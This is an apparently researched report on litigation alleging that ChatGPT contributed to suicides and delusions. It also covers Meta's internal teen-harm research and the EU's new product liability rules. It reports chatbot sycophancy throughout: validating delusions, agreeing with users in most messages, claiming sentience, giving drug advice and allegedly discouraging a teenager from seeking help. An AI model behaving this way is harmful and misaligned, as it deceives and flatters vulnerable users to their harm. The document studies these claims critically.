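| Shamblin | 25STCV32382 | Zane Shamblin, 23, died |
| Enneking | CGC-25-630809 | Joshua Enneking, 26, died |
| Fox | 25STCV32379 | Joe Ceccanti, 48, died |
| Irwin | CGC-25-630811 | Jacob Irwin, 30, delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Madden | 25STCV32383 | Hannah Madden, 32, delusions and suicidal thoughts |
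| Brooks | 25STCV32386 | Allan Brooks, 48, delusions |

The judge added four newer cases: First County Bank (CGC-25-631477), DeCruise (26CU003118C), Jacquez (26CV165635) and Gray (26STCV00988). The coordinated cases form Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported the coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it, perhaps because a case that is further along usually has to wait for the others.

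The lawsuits are hard to count. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) put the total at 13, but the coordination order lists 12, because the judge left out a case whose lawyers had not shown that they gave proper notice. One event can also produce two suits. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. First County Bank sued in state court for the mother's estate. About three weeks later another law firm sued in federal court for Soelberg's estate, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* recounts. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the second suit.

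Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026) counted at least ten suits against OpenAI and Character.AI's owner by the end of 2025 in *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*. By May 2026 there were more than two dozen against chatbot makers, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*. Most concern GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in May 2024 and retired in February 2026. The number of suits therefore kept rising after GPT-4o was retired. California generally allows two years to sue for an injury or a death, so the number could keep rising into 2028 without any new injuries from GPT-4o.

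State governments have also sued. Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner in January 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight states share the same outside lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent judgements about the evidence.

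New private suits also target other companies. A North Carolina couple's case against Google reached federal court in November 2026. They allege that Google's Gemini chatbot, which their daughter used on a school laptop, drew the healthy 13-year-old into an obsession that endangered her life, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

A trial in the coordinated cases still looks some way off. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the proceeding, was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The plaintiffs expect to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses before any trial.

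### Defective design and failure to warn

The plaintiffs argue that GPT-4o was dangerous because of how OpenAI designed it. It remembered intimate details from earlier chats, imitated human empathy, kept conversations going and was available all night. It also tended to flatter users and agree with them, which is known as sycophancy. The plaintiffs say these features made people dependent on the chatbot and reinforced despair or delusions.

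California law has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, if a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker is liable unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A chatbot's memory, for example, saves users from repeating details such as their allergies, but it also lets a despairing teenager resume the same conversation each night. The Raines argue that OpenAI had a safer alternative, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material and could have cut off conversations about self-harm in the same way (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)).

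Failure to warn is a separate claim. A product with a reasonable design can still be defective if its maker knew, or could have known, of a danger that users would not recognise, and failed to warn them about it. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. A parent might say that she would have checked her son's chats if she had known what they could contain.

In its answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It also argued that ChatGPT is a service, to which strict product liability does not apply, and that forcing it not to discuss self-harm would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If courts accept that ChatGPT is a service, plaintiffs will have to prove carelessness. If they accept the free speech argument, some plaintiffs may lose however strong their medical evidence is, without any ruling on whether their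 injuries were real.

The state suits mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public about how safe its products were, and they largely leave aside whether ChatGPT caused psychological harm. A state can generally win such a case without proving that ChatGPT injured any particular person, so a victory would add little to the evidence on causation, although documents disclosed during the litigation might add more.

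In a private suit, causation is probably the hardest thing to prove. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told *The New York Times*, in an article republished by The Star, that identifying a single cause is impossible in most of these cases. Under California law, however, a plaintiff has to show only that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if depression, drugs or a family crisis also contributed. The conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

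This test is difficult to meet for people who were already ill. In July 2026 a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking and that a suicide attempt followed (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). Mania can make people talk all night, including to a chatbot. Frances and colleagues expect companies to argue that heavy use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. They compare this to the long dispute over whether cannabis causes psychosis or people who are becoming psychotic use more cannabis.

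### What the Raine logs can prove

The Raines used the conversations in their complaint as evidence of what the chatbot did. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help and discussed ways to end his life. One of their lawyers told PolitiFact that it "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said."

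In a court filing described by Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI used the same conversations to argue that Adam's problems predated his use of ChatGPT. It said he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, and had written that people he trusted ignored him when he reached out to them. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lead lawyer called the filing disturbing and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use by talking to the chatbot in the way it was built to talk.

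All of these numbers can be correct. ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide do not measure how often it encouraged suicide, because a message urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions it, and the chatbot tends to write longer messages than its users do. But even if each of about 100 referrals accounts for one mention, more than 1,100 remain. The referrals are equally hard to interpret, since they might show that the safeguards worked, or that the system detected about 100 times that the boy was in danger and continued the conversation. The 377 flags are better evidence for the family on one point, because they suggest that OpenAI could have noticed the danger while he was alive.

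Nobody can tell from the logs what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. The logs also contain only his account of the people around him. His statement that people ignored him may be accurate, or it may reflect how things seemed to a depressed teenager.

The public has seen these conversations mostly in excerpts quoted by the two sides. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the lawsuit quoted "selective portions" of them. The company filed fuller transcripts under seal. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and said it would follow the court's decision.

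### How "AI psychosis" reached the courts

In a 2023 editorial, *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard first suggested that talking to something so humanlike, while knowing it was a machine, might feed delusions in vulnerable people. He had no cases to support this at the time, but in 2025 users, relatives and journalists began sending him some.

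The press then popularised the idea. *Rolling Stone* reported in May 2025 on people whose partners had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing cosmic truths to them, and *The New York Times* ran similar stories that summer. In August Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, posted online that he had seen a dozen people in hospital that year after they lost touch with reality in connection with AI. By then journalists commonly used the phrase "AI psychosis". Many psychiatrists disliked it because the reports mostly described delusions, whereas psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disordered thought. "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and "AI-related delusions" describes the reports better.

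Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter and one of the November plaintiffs, was involved at nearly every stage. He spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT, which persuaded him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He gave his transcript to *The New York Times*, which published his story in August, and worked with the Human Line Project, a support group that collects accounts of harm from chatbots.

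In their San Francisco Superior Court petition to coordinate the eight cases, the lawyers asserted that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users" and gave the condition a more medical name, listing "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms in every case. They included it in Adam Raine's case, although the publicly known facts of that case concern suicide and his parents had different lawyers by then. The repeated wording looks more like a template than eight separate medical assessments. The lawyers also had a legal reason to use one name, because a common injury helps to show that cases belong together. They proposed calling the proceeding the ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation, but the court chose a title that names no injury.

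Frances and colleagues report that by April 2026 lawyers were advertising for clients with claims of psychological harm from chatbots. Some approached families directly. After a California student named Sam Nelson died in May 2025, his mother at first blamed the drugs he had taken. She then read his conversations with ChatGPT, which had given him detailed advice about using the drugs, and told a news site. Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, contacted her soon afterwards. The family were reluctant to sue, but did so in May 2026 after Jain argued that a lawsuit might change OpenAI's behaviour where publicity had not.

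In this case, the mother first blamed ChatGPT because of the chat log, not the prospect of money, and the lawyer turned that blame into a claim. They may have identified a cause of her son's death that nobody would otherwise have recorded, since a death register would probably show only the drugs. But if he would have taken the same risks using advice from the internet, they may have only relabelled a drug death as a chatbot harm.

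Lawsuits can aim to change products as well as win money. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, describes the Raine case in its *Litigation Case Study* as a chance to drive change across the industry. A lawyer who wants to change a product has good reason to choose the most shocking cases, which are unlikely to be typical.

### Evidence from outside the lawsuits

Doctors have published detailed accounts of single patients. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs show that the chatbot reassured her that she was not crazy. But she had also gone without sleep and taken a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered with treatment but relapsed some months later, again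 while sleeping little and using a chatbot heavily. The case shows that a chatbot can validate a delusion as it forms, but not whether she would have become ill without one.

Another patient shows how misleading the label can be. Doctors in Seattle reported in 2025 on a 60-year-old man who became paranoid and began hallucinating after he replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide. He had apparently done so after consulting ChatGPT, though his doctors never saw the conversation. A newspaper could fairly call this psychosis linked to AI, but bromide poisoning caused it, and flattery played no part.

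Health records can cover far more people. Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions, and others who seemed to have benefited. The notes ended in mid-2025, before most of the publicity, so few of the doctors can have been expecting to find such harm. Many therefore probably never asked about chatbots, and the true number could be much higher. The study had no comparison group and covered only people already receiving psychiatric care, so it does not show whether chatbots make healthy people ill.

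Experiments can test the product directly. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues ran 16 scripted conversations with each of eight language models, using simulated users who grew steadily more delusional. The models often went along with the delusions. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested help or otherwise tried to intervene. This is good evidence of how those models behaved, and it does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. However, because the users were scripted, the researchers could not measure harm, and companies have since replaced the models.

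In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers randomised the type of conversation, not the amount, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The study also had no comparison group of people who didn't use the chatbot, and a sample of 981 over four weeks is far too small to study a rare illness such as psychosis.

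Companies have the largest datasets. In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, this comes to:

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania

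800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent

The figure of 560,000 is based on signs that OpenAI's software detected in conversations, not on a count of injuries, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, about 2.7 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have it, so people who were already ill could account for all 560,000. The estimate might also be too low, since someone can have severe delusions that don't show in their conversations with ChatGPT.

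### How many cases chance would produce

If enough people use a product, some of them will fall ill while using it. A meta-analysis by Jongsma and colleagues (2019), *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, found that about 26.6 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. The lawyers' petition gives ChatGPT 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million worldwide. If chatbots had no effect on psychosis:

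67,700,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 18,000 American users with a first psychosis each year

900,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 239,000 users worldwide

The same reasoning applies to suicide. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and at that rate roughly 9,500 of the American users would. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reasoned similarly in a September 2025 interview that if about 15,000 people die by suicide each week and a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, some 1,500 of them had probably talked to it.

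Most of those 18,000 people may have used ChatGPT only for homework or emails, and nobody would blame it for their illness. But if 1% of American users talk to it for hours every day, that is 677,000 people, and about 180 of them a year would develop psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. Many would presumably tell the chatbot about their new beliefs, leaving long and disturbing logs. Even a few hundred lawsuits therefore cannot show that chatbots make more people psychotic.

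The calculation does not show that chatbots are harmless either. If heavy use doubled the risk, it would cause about 180 extra cases a year, but this would raise the total among American users by only 1%, which national statistics would almost certainly miss. The calculation also does not settle any individual case, because a log in which the chatbot repeatedly endorses a delusion is stronger evidence than the fact that a patient used a chatbot.

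To detect an excess, researchers would need to compare groups of users. In a one-year study of 200,000 heavy users and 200,000 similar light users, they would expect about 53 first psychoses in each group if heavy use made no difference, and about 106 among the heavy users if it doubled the risk. A gap that large would hardly ever arise by chance. The diagnoses would have to come from medical records, because people who have read about AI psychosis might report their own symptoms differently.

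That study would still face the problem that made lawyers seem to slow recovery from whiplash. People often sleep badly and withdraw from friends in the months before a first psychosis, and both could lead them to spend more time with a chatbot. Researchers could reduce the problem by measuring use a year or more before the first symptoms, but random assignment would be better. Companies already assign users at random when they test new versions. OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o this way and found that users liked it, then released it on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering.

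A company could run the same kind of test and compare signs of crisis in the two groups. The groups would need to be very large, because only about 22 in a million people would normally have a first episode of psychosis in a given month. The company could not ethically expose people to a version it believed to be dangerous, but it often has to choose between two versions without knowing which is safer.

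The dates of the lawsuits are a poor substitute for such a test. All eight original cases allege harm from GPT-4o in or after April 2025, but this is weak evidence that something went wrong with the product that spring, because the petitioners deliberately grouped cases about the same version and the number of users was growing fast. The April update also cannot explain Adam Raine's death, which happened two weeks before its release.

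### Compared with railway spine

Nobody recorded what a railway collision did to a Victorian passenger's spine, so Erichsen could propose an invisible injury that no one could disprove. In chatbot cases, the chat log records the alleged cause word for word, with the time of each message. A psychiatrist can check whether a delusion appears first in the user's messages or the chatbot's, and whether the user's doubts faded after the chatbot dismissed them. However, the illness may have started before the first message in the log.

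Researchers have obtained some chat logs without going through a court. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed Brooks's transcript and found that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in more than 85% of a sample of 200 messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. It found that users showed signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

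These logs came from people who believed they had been harmed, just as the X-rays in the asbestos lawsuits came from people with a positive reading. Nobody knows how often a chatbot agrees so readily with users who stay well. Researchers could find out by mixing such logs with those of equally heavy users who did not become ill, and asking psychiatrists to judge the chatbot's messages without knowing which group each user belonged to. If the chatbot had flattered both groups equally, flattery alone could not explain why only some users became ill.

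The medical dispute also differs. Victorian doctors argued over whether passengers were ill at all, whereas five of the eight original ChatGPT cases concern people who died. Feigning cannot explain those deaths, although the families could be mistaken about the cause. Feigning is also unlikely to explain the delusions in the earliest logs. Brooks wrote his messages in May 2025, three months before anyone had sued OpenAI over a user's mental health, so he would have had to fake his beliefs for 300 hours with no prospect of a claim. Logs from 2026 onwards are weaker evidence against feigning, because a user who has seen a law firm's advertisement could write them with a lawsuit in mind.

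## Meta's internal research and its use in court

A family can read one user's chat log, but only the company can compare millions of users. If the company does this research and finds harm, lawyers can use the findings against it, whereas a company that never looks can say it did not know. Lawsuits over teenagers' mental health made public years of internal research at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They also gave Meta's lawyers a reason to tell researchers to cut parts of their work.

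### The reward for ignorance

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), Wendy Wagner argued that American law punishes manufacturers for studying their products. Someone who blames a chemical for her cancer needs scientific evidence that the chemical can cause it. She can rarely afford to produce that evidence, and the manufacturer has good reason not to. Wagner reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. Wagner's complaint was about questions that ordinary testing could have answered, not those beyond any realistic experiment, such as one that would need six million rodents.

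Suppose a company sees a one-in-five chance that its product makes people ill, and would owe $1 billion if the victims could prove it. If nobody does any research, they have a 5% chance of proving it. If they can obtain the company's own study, they have a 60% chance. The company's expected bill is:

No study: 0.2 × 0.05 × $1 billion = $10 million

Study: 0.2 × 0.60 × $1 billion = $120 million

The study adds $110 million to the company's expected bill, not counting the scientists' pay. It might still be worthwhile if the results let the company fix the product before many people are hurt.

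One reply is that a duty to test or to warn removes this reward. A company that must warn of dangers it could have discovered cannot use ignorance as a defence, and in the example a penalty of more than $110 million for failing to test would make the study cheaper than skipping it. Wagner answered that the claimant must also prove causation, which she cannot do without research, whatever the company should have known. Good testing does not reliably protect a company either. Some states excuse a manufacturer whose testing matched the best science of its time, but others do not, and plaintiffs can often choose where to sue.

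In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) proposed liability rules that would make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know. The quality of the research would still matter, since a company could meet a duty to test with a study too small to detect harm. Wagner (2004) also warned that companies invest in discrediting other people's research when the stakes are high.

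### What Meta's researchers found

Meta researched teenagers extensively, partly because understanding them helps a company keep their attention. A presentation from May 2020, "Teen Fundamentals", combined neuroscience with nearly 80 of Meta's own product studies. It described teenagers as driven by emotion, novelty and reward, without a mature frontal cortex to restrain them. One diagram linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. The presentation became evidence in a lawsuit by New Mexico. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes it, along with the following research.

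| Date | What Meta examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Design features | Autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Recommendations to adults it classed as groomers | 26% of the people recommended were teenagers |
| August 2022 | One week of teenagers' Instagram use | 18.3% showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used it at hours when most people sleep |
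| June 2023 | Young users' well-being | The youngest users were most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives |

These results describe behaviour and opinions, not illness. A girl on Instagram at 2 a.m. may be losing sleep because of it, or may have opened it because she could not sleep. Without Instagram, she might be watching YouTube instead.

Meta also ran an experiment, which could in principle separate cause from effect. In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. The public learned of it in November 2025 from court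 papers filed by school districts suing the company.

LegalReader reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study was a pilot meant to find a way round expectation effects, in which people who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better simply because they have given it up. Stone said Meta stopped because the pilot failed to do this. Some staff disagreed at the time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact* reports that one researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another compared keeping quiet about the findings to the tobacco industry's conduct.

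Stone's objection is reasonable, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so. But it is a better reason to improve the study than to abandon it. Meta, unlike most outside researchers, could have sent fewer notifications to a random group of users without telling them, then asked them and a comparison group the same questions about their mood.

The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. Project Mercury shows that Meta had relevant evidence that Congress and the public had not seen. It does not prove Meta's answer false, because it tested the effects of a week without Facebook rather than Instagram's effects on girls.

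### Lawyers' advice to researchers

The dispute over legal advice began with four documents from November 2022 to July 2023, in which Meta researchers discussed what the company's lawyers had told them. Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health at the time. Two of the documents concerned advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth was about changes to a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

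Meta claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence unless the client sought it to commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams applied that exception in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* and told Meta to hand over the documents. She found only probable cause, and expressly did not decide whether Meta had acted on the advice in order to commit misconduct. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

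Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and disagreed with Williams. The federal magistrate judge found that nobody had destroyed evidence, because Meta still had the versions from before and after the advice. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains that the judge kept the lawyers' advice secret but ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could compare the two. Meta had apparently never made the proposed cuts to the first two documents. Meanwhile, Meta asked the DC Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's orders, but the court refused in July, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

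The other California ruling, by a Los Angeles judge, matters more for future research. It protects lawyers' advice about what a company should study, how to describe the findings and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence. Plaintiffs may tell jurors that a company did not publish a study, but they cannot obtain the legal advice behind the decision. The condition about evidence preserves existing studies, but it does not stop a lawyer from persuading a company not to start one.

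The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) defends this secrecy on the grounds that lawyers routinely correct loose wording, such as one employee's speculation presented as the company's conclusion, and that companies will stop asking for advice if it may become public. This is a fair defence of correcting a researcher who writes "Instagram causes depression" on the basis of one survey, but a weaker defence of removing data. At a trial in August 2026, state lawyers revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before Instagram's chief executive, Adam Mosseri, saw it, to reduce "litigation exposure risk". Mosseri said this was news to him, according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. If so, fear of lawsuits had kept the information from the person best placed to act on it.

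Meta also claimed attorney-client privilege far too widely. In September a federal judge ordered it to recheck 300 documents, after the plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a culture of abuse and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv" (Law360, *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). In a larger review that followed, Meta had by mid-November reversed its decision to withhold or redact about 93% of the documents examined so far, according to the plaintiffs' request for sanctions, described in *Meta Accused of Hiding Evidence in Teen Addiction Lawsuits, Faces Sanctions* (Lozano, 2026). Many of those documents may contain nothing about harm. Tens of thousands of records reached the plaintiffs more than 18 months late. Meta says its lawyers acted in good faith and calls the sanctions request a litigation tactic. The judge will hear arguments on 14 December.

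### The 2026 trials and the settlement

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty was $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would not have used it if they had known. The 75,000 is therefore an estimate of misinformed teenagers, equal to about two-fifths of Instagram's average monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state, and the jury did not have to find that any of them had become ill.

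The judge decided the second part of the case without a jury. On 6 August the New Mexico First Judicial District Court ruled that Meta had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, and that its platforms were a cause of a mental health crisis among the state's young people. Meta's documents helped to show what the company knew and how it designed its products. The judge relied mainly on witnesses who worked with children, outside research and public health data to decide whether social media had made teenagers ill.

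Zachary Ward, a health scientist who testified for the state, analysed a 2023 survey of the state's school students. He estimated that 21% of those aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. As a simplified example of how such an estimate works, suppose 150 of 500 heavy users are depressed, compared with 100 of 500 light users. If heavy users had the light users' rate, there would be 50 fewer cases, so the calculation attributes 50 of the 250 cases, or 20%, to heavy use. But if the 50 extra cases were teenagers who became heavy users because they were already depressed, heavy use caused none of those cases.

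Ward adjusted for other influences the survey had recorded, but a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first. Jean Twenge, another of the state's experts, cited studies that followed teenagers over time and experiments in which people cut down on social media. Meta's experts replied that the research did not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge thought this approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, which a civil court can do because it does not need scientific certainty.

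Even if Ward's estimate is right, it covers all social media, not just Meta's platforms. In a 2024 survey that the judge cited, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Meta's internal documents also could not show how much of the harm Meta caused, but they gave the public data that outsiders could not have collected, such as the share of teenagers on Instagram in the middle of the night. However, plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen the most damaging documents, so studies that found no harm are less likely to have become well known.

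A larger case, brought jointly by many states, went to trial in a California federal court in August. The jury was advisory, so its verdict would not have bound the judge, and it never gave one. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). It also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. Meta (2026) presented the agreement as a new standard for the industry and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. The sum does not measure how many teenagers Meta injured, because the states accused the company of hiding harm as well as causing it.

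Individual teenagers still have to prove what caused their illnesses. In September, lawyers in Los Angeles argued over whether jurors in the next trials should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Meta's research on millions of users cannot establish whether Instagram or violence at home caused a particular plaintiff's depression.

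### Whether AI companies now publish less

It is not clear whether AI companies have published more or less about harm to users since people began suing them. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company released estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis, so the lawsuit did not stop it from publishing altogether. A company accused of ignoring a danger may even want to show that it is measuring that danger. But one publication by one company is not enough to establish a trend, and OpenAI might have released more if nobody had sued.

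Settling the question requires knowing how many studies companies start, not only how many they publish. If a company publishes four of its eight studies before a lawsuit and six of thirty afterwards, it will look more open to outsiders, even though the share it publishes has fallen from half to a fifth. To see this, they would need a list of every study the company began, including those it stopped, and usually only a court can obtain one. Project Mercury took five years to become public, so a similar study that an AI company abandoned in 2026 might stay hidden until 2031.

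## The European Union's new product liability rules

Lawyers in much of Europe would have struggled to obtain Meta's internal research, because courts there have traditionally ordered companies to hand over far fewer documents than American courts do. An EU law that takes effect on 9 December 2026 should narrow this difference for people injured by defective products, and it expressly counts AI systems as products.

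The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024), also known as Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive that introduced strict liability for defective products but left it unclear whether software was a product. As a directive, it instructs member states to change their own laws.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old rules covered only products sold before that day, so a product launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed the mistake. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so Europeans who blame GPT-4o for an injury will have to rely on those, since OpenAI retired the model in February.

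### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant must prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, its intended users and how people will foreseeably use it, including some misuse, especially by children. A manufacturer cannot escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect, so a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would not be enough by itself.

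Software counts as a product even if people use it online for free, as long as the supplier is acting commercially. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would therefore probably fail in the EU. Open-source software is exempt if developers share it outside any commercial activity.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product went on sale. A software company can no longer use this defence for updates under its control, such as the one that made GPT-4o too flattering. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) raised the possibility that a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning would count as beyond the manufacturer's control. The directive's preamble rules this out by stating that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

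### Which injuries count

The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The preamble, which guides judges but does not bind them, defines this as damage that a doctor has certified, that affects the person's general state of health and that could require treatment. It adds that courts should take the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases into account.

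A claim can succeed even if doctors do not accept "AI psychosis" as a diagnosis. A psychiatrist can diagnose delusional disorder, which is in the classification, and the court can then decide whether the chatbot caused it. Someone who became lonely or frightened after months of using one has no claim without a diagnosis.

This rule gives people a reason to see a doctor, who may record illnesses that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. It also gives them a reason to want a diagnosis for ordinary unhappiness. Adjustment disorder, diagnosed when someone copes badly with a stressful event, is so close to ordinary distress that two honest doctors could disagree about whether a patient has it.

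Countries may apply the medical recognition requirement differently. The Dutch draft law does not mention it, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) point out in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. Dutch courts might therefore compensate distress that courts elsewhere would reject. Or they might read the requirement into the law, because the directive generally forbids states to be more generous than it is. National law also decides whether a claimant receives anything for pain and suffering on top of lost wages and treatment costs.

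### Which harms fall outside

Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough on their own for a claim under these rules. If a biased hiring program rejects a woman, she cannot use the rules to claim the salary she would have earned. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money.

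Most of the losses in the Dutch and British software scandals were financial. Under rules like these, a subpostmaster with diagnosed depression might have recovered the earnings she lost through illness, but not the £5,000 she paid to cover a false shortfall. People with such losses may still have claims under other laws, such as contract, data protection or discrimination law. If those claims are harder to win, claimants have a reason to present a financial loss as an illness.

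### Disclosure of evidence

Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. According to the preamble, a company may have to create new documents from its existing data. A court could perhaps order a chatbot maker to tabulate how often its systems flagged signs of a crisis under each version of the model.

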